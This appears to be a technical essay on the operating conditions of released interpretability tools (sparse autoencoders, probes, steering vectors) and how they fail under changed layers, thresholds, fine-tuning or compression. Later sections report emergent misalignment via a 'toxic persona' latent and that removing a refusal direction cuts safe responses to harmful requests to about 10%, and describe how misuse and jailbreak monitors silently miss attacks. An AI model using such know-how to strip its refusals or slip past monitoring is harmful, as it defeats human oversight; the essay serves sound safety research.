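# Documenting the valid operating envelope of released interpretability artifacts

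## What is released and what its validity depends on

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers who study language models often release their work as small files, called *interpretability artifacts*. To make one, a researcher records the numbers that a model computes while it processes text and fits a tool to them. Other people download the tool and apply it to their own prompts, often on a slightly different model. The main kinds are dictionaries, which break a model's internal activity into parts; probes, which detect some property such as harmful intent; and steering vectors, which change how the model behaves.

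An artifact's *operating envelope* is the set of conditions under which someone has shown that it does what its maker claims. Nothing in the file enforces these conditions. When they aren't met, the artifact usually still runs and returns numbers that look reasonable.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one an ID number. For example, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) shows "cat" becoming token 1777. The model looks up the ID's vector, which is a list of thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP, which works on each token separately. The model uses the last vector to compute a probability for every possible next token.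 The Llama 2 model that Braun studied has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

The vector at one layer for one token is an *activation*. Each layer adds to the vector it receives rather than overwriting it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) use the term *residual stream* for the running total of the original token vector and the output of every layer so far. All steering relies on the stream being a sum, which lets someone add a vector of their own that later layers will process with the rest.

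Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged set of axes. One could rotate the whole space, rotate the weight matrices to match, and the model would write exactly the same text, but a probe fitted before the rotation would be useless. A model's activations may therefore have changed even if its answers have not.

### The artifacts and their formulas

A *dictionary* is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It has an encoder and a decoder, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, Google's account of its dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models, define in essentially this way:

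f = σ(E·x + b)

x̂ = D·f + d

Here x is the activation, E and D are learned matrices, and b and d are learned offsets. The list f holds one strength for each learned direction, and there are many more directions than x has numbers. The function σ sets most strengths to zero. In the JumpReLU design that Google uses, each direction has its own threshold, and any strength below it becomes zero. The decoder multiplies each of the few remaining directions by its strength and adds the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. A direction together with its strength on a given token is a *latent*. Training balances the squared error between x and x̂ against the number of active latents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on activations of 2,304 numbers, with target averages of 80 to 320 active latents per token.

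A *probe* is a small classifier. In its simplest form it multiplies each activation by a learned vector w and averages over the n tokens of the text:

s = (1/n)·Σ w·xⱼ

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, add a constant to s, map the result to a value between 0 and 1, and flag the text if that value exceeds a threshold τ. They chose τ on validation data by minimizing a weighted mix of missed attacks and false alarms, with false alarms on harmless traffic weighted most heavily. A user who weighs these errors differently therefore needs a different τ, even on the same model.

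A *steering vector* v changes the activation instead of reading it:

x → x + c·v

The number c is the *steering coefficient*, and a negative c steers in the opposite direction. The vector v is usually a difference of averages. Braun completed each of 250 multiple-choice questions twice, once with the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the answer that does not, and recorded the activation at the answer letter after layer 13. Braun averaged the differences between the paired activations and added the result at the same layer during generation.

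### Four measures

*Unexplained variance* (FVU) compares a dictionary's error with the error of a trivial guess, the average activation x̄:

FVU = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² / mean of ‖x − x̄‖²

A fraction of variance unexplained of zero means perfect reconstruction, and a value of one means the dictionary does no better than guessing the average activation. The value can exceed one on activations unlike those the dictionary was fitted to. *Explained variance* is one minus this fraction.

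*Loss increase* measures how much worse the model predicts the next token when the tester replaces the true activation with x̂ and runs the rest of the model. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the token that actually follows, so an increase of 0.1 means roughly 10% less probability on the right token. The two measures can diverge. McDougall and colleagues found that unexplained variance was roughly comparable across the places where they fitted dictionaries, but loss increase was consistently higher in the residual stream, so errors of similar relative size harmed prediction more there.

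The common measure for probes is *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for research. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of lie detection from activations, uses it as the main measure for that reason. The study leaves for future work the strict false positive limits that a working lie detector would need.

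*Recall at a fixed false positive rate* is the share of harmful texts the probe catches when its threshold is set so that, say, 1% of harmless texts trigger it. Even 1% may be far too high. A service with a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, would get about 10,000 false alarms and at most 100 real ones. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would produce more false alarms than such a service could handle.

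For a reused probe, the relevant measures are recall and the false positive rate at the published threshold. If a model update lowers every score by the same amount, AUROC doesn't change, and neither does recall at 1% false positives if the tester resets the threshold on the new data. But a user who kept the published threshold now misses attacks.

Scores are also noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one unchanged dictionary five times with different random seeds. A score for how well a handful of latents classify concepts varied by 0.2% of its mean. Another score, which tests whether switching off chosen latents harms one classifier and spares the rest, varied by 23% at one setting and fell during training at another. Reconstruction error separated dictionaries most cleanly, but it doesn't measure everything people want from a dictionary.

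### Evidence for one claim is not evidence for another

Makers of these artifacts may claim that a dictionary reconstructs activations, that a probe or latent detects a property, that a written explanation of a latent is correct, or that a vector changes behaviour. These different claims are easy to confuse because they all involve directions in the same space. *SAEBench* (2025), the usual test suite for dictionaries, scores such abilities separately because tuning for one can worsen another.

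Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, which let them check whether a dictionary had found the right ones. In their more realistic setting, four dictionary designs reconstructed the activations about equally well, each explaining about 71% of the variance. But three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost exclusively the most frequent ones.

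In the standard test of explanations, a language model describes when a latent is active, and a model then uses only that description to pick out the texts that activate it. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries on real activations while holding some of the dictionaries' parts at or near random values. These scored 0.87 on such a test, against 0.90 for normal dictionaries. A high score shows that the description predicts when the latent is active, but it is weak evidence that the latent is a unit the model itself uses.

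Users are most likely to go wrong by assuming that a vector that detects a property can also change the model's behaviour, since a probe's vector w and a steering vector v look alike on disk. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked a small Gemma model about places that do not exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a probe distinguished invented names from real ones with an AUROC of 1.000. But when they added the difference between the two average activations, the model refused less and made up more. They also found a latent that was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but amplifying it up to fifty times did not change how often the model refused.

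A direction that detects a behavior can sometimes also control it. In the same model, one direction predicted whether an answer would be wrapped in code-block markers, and adding that direction removed the markers. Galeone and colleagues looked for an angle between directions that would predict whether detection and control coincide, but found none that worked.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) adds support for a general rule that would otherwise rest on one small model and two behaviours. It uses three models from different families and a continuous range of directions, from one tuned to classify to the plain difference of averages. It compares steering effects at equal disturbance to unrelated text, so that no direction does better just because it was applied more strongly. For truthfulness and sentiment, steering favoured directions nearer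 the difference of averages than probing did in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The likely reason is that a good classifier discounts directions in which activations vary a lot for other reasons, and those directions may matter for steering.

### How artifacts reach their users

Makers mostly publish on Hugging Face, a hosting site for models and data. The open-source library SAELens loads a dictionary from there in one call, given the release and file names. Neuronpedia, a web platform run by the organization that maintains SAELens, lets visitors search more than 50 million latents and vectors, each with a page showing the texts on which it is most active. Visitors can also steer a model from the browser or through an API without opening the paper behind the vector they picked.

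According to SAELens' *Usage Guide*, a loaded dictionary can include the model's name, the site and the context length. But users don't have to check these fields, and the dictionary can be run on any vector of the right length. The library's quick-start example feeds random numbers into a published dictionary and gets latents back.

In a hypothetical case, a team downloads a probe that detects requests to write malware. Its maker fitted it on the output of layer 12, counting from 0, and reports 90% recall at 1% false positives. The team runs the model in Hugging Face's Transformers library and takes item 12 from the list of hidden states. That list begins with the token embeddings, so item 12 is the output of layer 11. Both vectors have 2,304 numbers, so the probe runs without error and returns scores between 0 and 1. At the published threshold, however, it catches only 40% of malware requests.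 The team has no labelled requests to test it on and takes the lack of alarms as a good sign. One community release, *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*, guards against this mistake by stating that layer L means item L + 1 in the list of hidden states.

### What a result depends on

The layer is one condition among several. A published result holds for a particular setting of each of these:

- Model checkpoint: the exact weights, which a model's name may not pin down. A base model, fresh from pretraining, and the instruction-tuned model made from it usually have vectors of the same length, so an artifact for one will run on the other.
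- Site: the layer, the component and the token positions. SAELens warns that different libraries use different names for the same place.
- Prompt template: the markers that set off the user's turn from the model's. Sadeghi and Becker used raw text without a template, although all three of their models had been through further training after pretraining. Anyone who applies their directions in an ordinary chat has changed this condition.
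- Special tokens, such as those for the start of a text or for padding. McDougall and colleagues left them out when they computed their scores, so the scores do not cover them.
- Activation scale. In Sadeghi and Becker's data the average variance per dimension, within one class of texts, was about 0.01 in the LLaMA model and 4,000 to 7,000 in the Gemma model. A steering vector of length 10 would be a heavy push in the first and would vanish in the second.
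- Numerical precision. Many users compress models to 8 or 4 bits per weight. Rounding shifts every activation slightly, and a latent just above its threshold can drop to zero.
- Input distribution: topic, language, length, and whether the people writing are trying to evade detection. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones.
- Threshold or steering coefficient. With a coefficient below 2.5, Galeone and colleagues' formatting vector left the markers in every answer; above 3.5 it removed them all.

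Software can change several of these at once. According to SAELens, the default way of loading a model in TransformerLens, a popular research library, alters the activations and "may break your SAE". The same model can also produce different outputs in different programs. In *Introducing*, the announcement of Neuronpedia's new engine for running models, Lin (2026) reported that comparisons across more than 50 models had revealed incorrect outputs in other engines.

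### Passed, failed, never tested

An operating envelope applies to a specific claim about an artifact. The malware probe, for example, may have an envelope for detecting requests but none for steering. Under given conditions, each claim is in one of three states. *Tested and passed* means that somebody measured the artifact under those conditions and it met a stated criterion, such as 80% recall at 1% false positives. *Tested and failed* means that somebody measured it and it fell short of the criterion. *Never tested* means that nobody has measured it under those conditions, so whether it would meet the criterion is unknown.

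Documentation that lists only successes doesn't let users distinguish known failures from untested cases. A known failure is a reason not to use the artifact, or to refit it. If a case is untested, the user can run the test themselves, which is called *revalidation*, and may well find that the artifact works.

The *tested range* of a condition is the span of values over which somebody measured performance. If a probe passed at 1,000 and 8,000 tokens, most people would trust it at 4,000, probably rightly, but at 32,000 they would be guessing. Combinations of conditions are harder to cover. A probe that passed on long English texts and short Portuguese ones has no result for long Portuguese ones. Eight conditions with three values each make 6,561 combinations, so the accurate entry for nearly all of them is "never tested".

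## Gemma Scope: what a major release tells its users

Gemma Scope is a collection of dictionaries that Google DeepMind publishes for its open Gemma models. The first set came out in August 2024 for Gemma 2, and Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025 for Gemma 3. The 2024 set alone contains more than 2,000 dictionaries, and making it took over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, so Google DeepMind was at least as able as any other maker to document an operating envelope.

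The documentation consists of technical papers and a *card*, the Hugging Face page from which people download the files. The card is enough to get a dictionary running, but most of the conditions that matter are only in the papers. Some are only in the 2024 paper, which covers an older generation of models.

### What Google tested in 2024

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained most of the *Gemma Scope* dictionaries on activations from base models run on the kind of text that Google had used to pretrain Gemma 1. They skipped padding and the tokens that mark the start and end of a text, and they stored all activations in 32-bit precision. During training they divided the activations by a fixed number, because typical sizes differ by orders of magnitude between layers. They then built that factor into the dictionaries' weights, so users should feed in raw activations without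 normalizing them.

The main test used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens (about 2.1 million tokens) from the same kind of text, again excluding special tokens. On its own, this test supports a fairly small envelope of mostly English pretraining text in sequences of up to 1,024 tokens.

Lieberum and colleagues then varied several conditions one at a time. To compare kinds of text, they measured the loss increase on different parts of The Pile, a public collection divided by source. The dictionaries did best on a set of formulaic mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament in many languages. They suggest this is probably because the training text was mostly English. From this result, a researcher who wants to study how Gemma 2 handles Portuguese, for example, knows to check a dictionary before reusing it.

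Gemma Scope reports that running both the language model and the dictionaries in bfloat16, a 16-bit format many people use to save memory, makes a negligible difference compared with 32-bit precision. It leaves coarser formats as an open problem, so the result doesn't extend to models compressed to 8 or 4 bits.

Gemma Scope also reports error by position in the text. The error is close to zero at the start and climbs quickly over the first few tokens. In the residual stream, it then keeps rising at a slowing rate. An average over 1,024 positions therefore somewhat overstates the error for very short prompts, and it doesn't show what happens at position 20,000. In a further test, dictionaries trained on the base model raised the loss only slightly when applied to an instruction-tuned model.

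### What Google repeated for Gemma Scope 2

McDougall and colleagues kept the main test as it was, with the same number and length of sequences. They did not repeat the tests by kind of text, precision or position. They describe only how their methods differ from those of 2024, so a reader who wants to know the training precision, or which tokens Google skipped in training, has to consult the earlier paper and assume nothing changed.

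It is reasonable to assume that Gemma Scope 2 inherits its predecessor's methods, but not its results. It was trained on a different model, Gemma 3, and on text that resembles Gemma 3's pretraining data instead of Gemma 1's. If the newer data contains more languages, the earlier weakness on Europarl may have shrunk or disappeared, but it may also remain. For a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary on multilingual text, the accurate entry is "never tested", even though its predecessor has a result.

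The dictionaries for instruction-tuned models changed the most. In 2024 Google released a few, trained on ordinary documents wrapped in Gemma's chat markers. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and generated answers with the matching Gemma model. They then continued training the base-model dictionaries on these chats, which are much closer to the model's inputs in real use than the wrapped documents were.

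It is less clear how well the resulting dictionaries perform on chats. McDougall and colleagues write that, unless they note otherwise, they tested on text like the training text, "i.e. the pretraining distribution of Gemma 3". That description fits only the base-model dictionaries, and the paper has no separate reconstruction score for chats. It is also unclear which models the published scores cover. The text refers to a figure for the middle of each Gemma model, but its caption mentions only residual stream dictionaries for the 1B model.

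The chat markers themselves are another gap. In 2024 Lieberum and colleagues skipped the markers that open the user's turn because activations there are much larger than elsewhere, and the newer paper doesn't mention them. Every chat begins with these markers, so anyone using a chat dictionary has to decide, without any results, whether to trust its latents there.

The intended uses go well beyond the test conditions. Google DeepMind (2025) presented the release as a way to debug and audit AI agents and to develop safeguards against jailbreaks, hallucinations and sycophancy. An agent's log can run to many thousands of tokens, and a jailbreak is deliberately unusual text. The dictionaries may well work on both, but good scores on 1,024-token stretches of pretraining text are weak evidence that they do.

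### Why skipped tokens and test length matter

Skipping a few special tokens may look like a technicality, but it can decide the score. In many models a small number of tokens, often the first in a text, have activations far larger than the rest, and nearly all of the excess lies along a single direction. A dictionary learns to reproduce that direction almost perfectly, because doing so removes most of the squared error. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, split unexplained variance into two parts to show the effect:

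FVU = w·FVU₁ + (1 − w)·FVU₂

Here w is the share of the variance along the dominant direction, FVU₁ is the fraction unexplained along it, and FVU₂ is the fraction unexplained in all other directions. Since FVU₁ is close to zero, FVU₂ is roughly FVU/(1 − w). If w is 0.9, a dictionary that leaves 2% of the total variance unexplained leaves about 20% of the variance unexplained outside the dominant direction, where most of the content is.

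Delisle and Tan tested twelve Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, all for the 1B model. The error outside the dominant direction was typically 2.1 times the overall error. One middle-layer dictionary left 12% of the variance unexplained overall and 27% outside that direction. For most of the 2024 dictionaries they tested, the two figures differed by less than 6%, so comparing the two releases' headline scores may mislead users about which reconstructs content better.

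Chunk length matters for a related reason. Delisle and Tan scored one dictionary for the small Pythia-160M model on text cut into chunks of different lengths. Unexplained variance was 2.4% with 128-token chunks and 11.9% with 2,049-token chunks. Outside the dominant direction, it changed little, from 19.4% to 17.8%. Short chunks contain a larger share of first tokens, whose huge activations add variance that the dictionary explains easily. Two makers could therefore report scores that differ by a factor of about five for equally good dictionaries, only because they used different chunk lengths.

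The choice of tokens matters even more for Qwen-Scope, a set of dictionaries that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2026 for seven of its Qwen models. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, explain that they dropped extremely large activations during training, most often those of the first token. They don't give the cutoff. Delisle and Tan therefore had to guess, and tried 5, 10 and 20 times the median size on dictionaries for Qwen3-8B:

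| Layer | Unexplained variance, all tokens | Cutoff at 5 or 10 times the median | Cutoff at 20 times the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 102% | 24% | 24% |
| 18 | 23% | 33% | 33% |
| 30 | 7% | 28% | 7% |

At layer 7, the dictionary does worse than guessing the average activation unless one removes the largest 0.8% of activations. At layer 18, removing them lowers the score, because they were easy to reconstruct and had raised the average score. At layer 30, the score depends on the cutoff for removing activations, since the loosest cutoff removes none. A user who doesn't know Alibaba's cutoff can't tell which of these scores describes the conditions the dictionary was made for.

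The filter can also do damage when someone puts the reconstruction back into the model. Delisle and Tan trained a GPT-2 dictionary with such a filter, and it did as well as an unfiltered one on ordinary tokens. But when they replaced the activations of all tokens, the model's loss was 5.32, against 4.11 with the unfiltered dictionary, which means it gave the right next token roughly 70% less probability. A user who knew about the filter could have left the large activations unchanged.

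### What is on the cards

Users who want a dictionary for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B model start from Google's card, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, which helps them choose a file. Google recommends dictionaries with about 64,000 or 256,000 latents and "medium" sparsity, which means 30 to 60 active latents per token, and adds that the best choice may depend on the use. But the card has no limitations section, and it omits the training text, the skipped tokens, the test set and the scores. It also leaves out a caution that McDougall and colleagues give in the paper, that researchers haven't agreed on a reliable measure of a dictionary's quality.

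As of August 2026 the card also contained errors. In one place it describes the main folder of residual stream dictionaries as trained on the 270M base model. The wrong size is fairly harmless, because the two models have activations of different lengths and the files won't run on the smaller one. The wrong training stage could do more harm, because a reader might take it as a reason to use the files on the 4B *base* model, where they would run without raising an error.

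The card's sample code tries to load layer 12 from the same folder. According to the paper, that folder holds layers 9, 17, 22 and 29, and layer 12 belongs to the equivalent folders for the 270M and 12B models. The sample also uses the narrowest width and the fewest active latents, although Google recommends neither a few lines later. The card also lists a folder of cross-layer transcoders, a related tool that, according to the same card, exists only for the two smallest models. Google probably used one template for many cards and missed some fields that needed changing.

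Google has put information about reuse on a card before. The card for *gemma-scope-9b-it-res*, from the 2024 release, has a section headed "Why aren't there more IT SAEs?" (IT means instruction-tuned). The section summarizes the test of base-model dictionaries on the instruction-tuned model and refers readers to the relevant part of the paper.

Qwen's card for its Qwen3-30B-A3B dictionaries lists the base model, the residual stream as the site, all 48 layers and the 100 active latents per token. It doesn't describe the training text or the filter on large activations, and its sample code runs the dictionary on every token, including the first. That may do little harm for this model, because Deng and colleagues saw the outlier activations mostly in two smaller ones. The card's only sentence on reuse says it is "also reasonable" in most situations to apply base-model dictionaries to versions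 with further training, but the card gives no measurement to support this.

The "Caution" section of the same card prohibits interfering with a model's capabilities for non-scientific purposes and producing harmful content, and violators lose their authorization. The section doesn't cover technical limitations, so a researcher can follow all of its rules and still misread a latent on a token that was absent from the dictionary's training data.

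Some small releases do better on particular points. The card for *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k50* is about two short paragraphs long, and Hugging Face flags its metadata as missing, but it gives the layer, the explained variance (about 0.77) and the training text (about 100 million tokens from the FineFineWeb collection). *REINS-SAE*, which accompanies a paper on steering refusals, has a table column for the compatible base model.

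Naming the training data helps users most when they can obtain it. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares five releases and lists the training data of Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope as proprietary. Users of these three releases can't draw a new sample from that data to check a published score, and they can only guess how much their own text differs from it. The chat prompts used for Gemma Scope 2's instruction-tuned dictionaries are an exception, because they come from two open collections.

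One small card, *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, does report a result on unfamiliar text, in a single line. The maker trained the dictionaries only on code and also tested them on "thinking" text, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A reconstruction-based score fell by 16% with the final dictionaries, but by only 8.5% with earlier versions trained on less than half as much code. The extra training apparently made the dictionaries worse on a different kind of text. The maker kept both versions available, so users can choose.

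### What software can read

A card only helps people who read it, but a program could check any condition stored with the file. SAELens has fields for some conditions. Its public listing for Qwen-Scope, Decode Research's *qwen3-30b-a3b-base*, shows three fields for each dictionary: an identifier, the site and the number of latents. Software could use these fields to detect a wrong layer, but not a first token that the makers had filtered out.

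Stored configuration fields can also mislead. Neuronpedia's *9-gemmascope-res-16k* page, which covers a 2024 dictionary on layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B, lists a context size of 1,024 tokens and gives a public version of The Pile as the dataset. But Lieberum and colleagues trained on Google's own text and used The Pile only for testing. The dataset field may record text that was later used to evaluate or display the dictionary. A program that read it as the training dataset would treat everything in The Pile as similar to the training text, including Europarl, where the dictionaries did worst. For a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary, Neuronpedia's *17-gemmascope-2-res-16k* page shows only "No Configuration Found" where the loading instructions should be.

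The table below shows where a user can find each condition for the two releases. "Paper only" means that the card omits it.

| Condition | Gemma Scope 2, 4B instruction-tuned | Qwen-Scope, 30B base |
|---|---|---|
| Model checkpoint | Card, with one contradictory sentence | Card |
| Layer and component | Card; exact numbers of the four main layers in paper only | Card |
| Training text | Paper only | Paper only |
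| Tokens skipped in training | 2024 paper only | Paper only, without the cutoff |
| Whether chat markers are covered | Not stated | Not applicable |
| Size and length of the test | Paper only | Not on the card |
| Numerical precision | 2024 paper only | Card, in the sample code |
| Results by kind of text | Not stated; 2024 paper has them for Gemma 2 | Not on the card |
| Results beyond 1,024 tokens | Not stated | Not on the card |
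| Use on other checkpoints | Not stated | Card, without a measurement |
| Known failures | Not stated | Not on the card |

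## Dictionaries used on fine-tuned and compressed models

Instead of running base models, most people use the instruction-tuned version, fine-tune it further on their own examples, or compress it to fit on cheaper hardware. Training a new dictionary for every variant would be expensive, so they usually reuse the base model's dictionary and hope it still works. Qwen's card describes this as reasonable but gives no measurement, though researchers have been measuring how well it works since 2024. A dictionary usually still reconstructs activations well after fine-tuning, but it is much less certain that each latent still matches its published explanation.

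### A good score and a bad one on Mistral-7B

In 2024 researchers trained two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents each, one on the base model Mistral-7B and one on its instruction-tuned (chat) version. Both were trained on activations from the residual stream at layer 16, halfway through the network, using ordinary text from The Pile. On the chat model, the chat dictionary explained 69.2% of the variance and the base dictionary explained 60.9%. Putting the reconstructions back into the model raised the loss by 0.08 with the chat dictionary and by 0.10 with the base dictionary, so the base dictionary seemed to transfer well.

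These figures exclude the roughly 0.2% of tokens with the largest activations, nearly all of them line breaks or the start-of-text marker. With those tokens included, the base dictionary explained only 32.2% of the variance in the chat model but still recovered 98.4% of the prediction loss.

Recovered loss is a rescaled version of the loss increase:

recovered = (L₀ − L̂) / (L₀ − L)

L is the model's normal loss, L̂ is its loss with the reconstruction in place, and L₀ is its loss when the tester replaces the activation with zeros. For the base dictionary, these were 1.70, 1.84 and 10.37. The model would also get a loss of 10.37 by guessing evenly among its 32,000 tokens, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. The base dictionary increased the loss by 0.14, nearly twice the chat dictionary's 0.08, but their recovered loss scores are 98.4% and 99.0%.

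The two measures also weight tokens differently. Explained variance depends on squared errors, so an error a hundred times larger counts ten thousand times as much. Loss counts each predicted token once, regardless of the size of its activation. Including the outliers raised the mean squared error from 1,327 to 724,350, but the increase in loss grew only from 0.10 to 0.14. Someone who checked only recovered loss would miss that the dictionary fails badly on certain tokens, but relying on explained variance alone might lead them to discard a dictionary that works on 99.8% of tokens.

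Fine-tuning can move the outliers, which makes them harder to skip. In the base version of a small Qwen model, every outlier was the opening marker, but in the chat version, 71% of the outliers were other tokens among the first ten. A list of tokens to skip made for the base model would miss most of the chat version's outliers.

Another test used a small sample of answers that the Mistral chat model had written itself. The model's normal loss on these was only 0.16, since a model predicts its own likeliest answers well. The base dictionary raised the loss to 0.49, though recovered loss was still 97.4%. The chat dictionary raised it almost as much, to 0.46. Most of the increase therefore came from the unfamiliar kind of text, and little came from using the base model's dictionary on the chat model.

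### A failure on Gemma and a cheap repair

Dictionaries for the first-generation Gemma 2B base model did not work on its instruction-tuned version, probably because the two models' weights differ far more than those of most base and instruction-tuned pairs.

Another team later tested a Gemma 2B that had been further trained first on instructions and then on Python code. Even without the outlier tokens, the base dictionary's unexplained variance rose from 0.03 to more than 11, meaning its reconstruction error was more than 11 times that of guessing the average activation. The loss increase went from 0.51 to 4.21. Nearly half of the latents were never active in the base model on a sample of 256,000 tokens, but almost all of them were active in the fine-tuned model. The same team had no such trouble with a Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics, where the loss increase went from 0.15 to 0.16.

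A simple comparison of activations gave some warning. The team ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and measured the *cosine similarity* of their activations, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma. Two cases can't establish a threshold, but a value like Gemma's is a good reason to distrust the dictionary until someone has tested it.

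When a dictionary transfers badly, users may be able to continue training it instead of training a new one. In the Mistral-7B tests, the base dictionary was trained on the chat model's activations for another 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million for a dictionary trained from scratch. With the outliers included, explained variance rose from 32.2% to 65.4%, close to the chat dictionary's 69.4%. The loss increase fell from 0.14 to 0.11. Google later used the same approach for Gemma Scope 2.

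The Mistral dictionary was an easy case, though, because it already worked on nearly all tokens. The Gemma dictionary might need far more training. A repaired dictionary is also a new artifact, because further training can change its latents, so explanations written for the old latents need to be checked again.

### Where reuse has worked

Google tested Gemma Scope's base dictionaries on 1,024 answers written by the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and compared them with dictionaries it had trained on the instruction-tuned model. Both raised the loss by nearly the same small amount, but the base dictionaries appeared to leave somewhat more variance unexplained. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly existing directions are active, and adds a few chat-specific directions that have little effect on the next token. A base dictionary that lacked those new directions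 would reconstruct activations less well without harming prediction much.

If they are right, a small increase in loss is no reassurance to a user looking specifically for what fine-tuning added. The comparison was also lenient, because Google's 2024 dictionaries for instruction-tuned models weren't trained on real chats either.

A user who moves from a base model to a chat model usually changes the text as well. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, separated the two effects. They trained dictionaries at three depths of six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then measured unexplained variance for the base model on pretraining text, the base model on chats, and the chat model on chats. Switching to chats raised unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model added another 2–3%. The Qwen models showed hardly any change, probably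 because their pretraining data already included many conversations. Dictionaries trained on the chat models and chats beat the transferred ones by about 9%, despite having a quarter as much training data.

How well a base dictionary works on a tuned model can also depend on depth. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned dictionaries at six layers of the instruction-tuned version of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which starts from masked tokens and fills them in over several steps. The two performed almost identically from layer 1 to layer 23. At layer 27, the deepest tested, the base dictionary raised the loss much more than the instruction-tuned one, most clearly on answers the model had written itself. These answers were only 30 tokens long, and longer ones were not tested. Galichin and colleagues went no deeper than about 75% of the way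 through their models, so their results don't show whether ordinary language models have a similar gap near the end.

The evidence so far concerns reconstruction, but *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) gives evidence about individual latents. The OpenAI team trained a dictionary of 2.1 million latents on the base model of GPT-4o and applied it to later versions, including some they had fine-tuned to give bad advice in one field, such as car maintenance. Such models often also give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

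The team steered the model with each of the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most on 44 test prompts, and narrowed these to ten that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. Adding one of them, the "toxic persona" latent, made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. On pretraining text, this latent was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. On chats, it was most active on jailbreaks and on passages that users had flagged as offensive, so its description differs somewhat between the two datasets.

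A dictionary trained on a model before any chat training can thus contain latents that control behaviour after two further rounds of training. But the team confirmed this by steering the models they wanted to understand. Their result supports the ten latents that passed and provides little evidence about the rest of the 2.1 million.

### Whether latents keep their meaning

An explanation of a latent usually describes the texts on which it was active in the base model. Fine-tuning can change when the latent is active while leaving its direction useful for reconstruction, which Galichin and colleagues call *feature drift*. This drift can make the explanation wrong without lowering any reconstruction score.

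To look for it, they ran base and chat models on the same text and kept the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13–17% of all tokens depending on depth. For each of these tokens they computed

overlap = latents active in both models / latents active in either model

The results ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. The dictionaries keep exactly 100 latents active per token, so the two models shared between 18 and 67 of them. The reconstructions still captured part of what fine-tuning had changed, because their squared error was only 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the base and chat activations.

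The overlap probably exaggerates the change. It was measured only on the tokens where the models differed most, and a dictionary that always activates 100 latents may swap many weak ones with little effect on the content. The refusal case study is more convincing because it also tests what the latents do.

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests during fine-tuning, and in many of them a single steering vector, the *refusal direction*, controls refusal. Galichin and colleagues applied the same dictionary to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and ranked the latents in each by how much more active they were on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Only 5 of the top 64 latents appeared in both rankings.

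They then combined each set of 64 latents into the best available approximation of the refusal direction and tested both approximations in the chat model. Removing the one built from the chat model's latents cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing the one built from the base model's latents cut it only to about 70%. Adding the chat version made the model refuse about half of all harmless requests, while adding the base version made it refuse fewer than 5%.

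Some of the difference may come from the prompts, because the base model has no chat template and was given prompts in a plainer format. Whatever the cause, someone who uses the base model to find latents for harmful requests and then monitors them in the chat model will mostly be watching the wrong latents.

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well a base dictionary can represent the refusal direction. They made chat versions of Gemma Scope's dictionaries for layers 12 to 16 of Gemma 2 2B by continuing to train them on real conversations. The base dictionaries' reconstruction of the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 to the original, compared with 0.98 for the chat versions.

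Yeo and colleagues describe the chat versions as slightly more faithful, but the gap is larger when measured by squared cosine, the share of a vector's squared length that lies along the right direction. The base reconstruction had 26% of its squared length outside that direction, compared with 4% for the chat reconstruction.

Their loss figures repeat the pattern from Mistral. The model's normal loss was 0.299 on answers it wrote itself. The base dictionaries raised this to 0.42–0.48, and the chat dictionaries raised it to only 0.32–0.34. The increase was four to seven times larger with the base dictionaries, but recovered loss was at least 98% for both.

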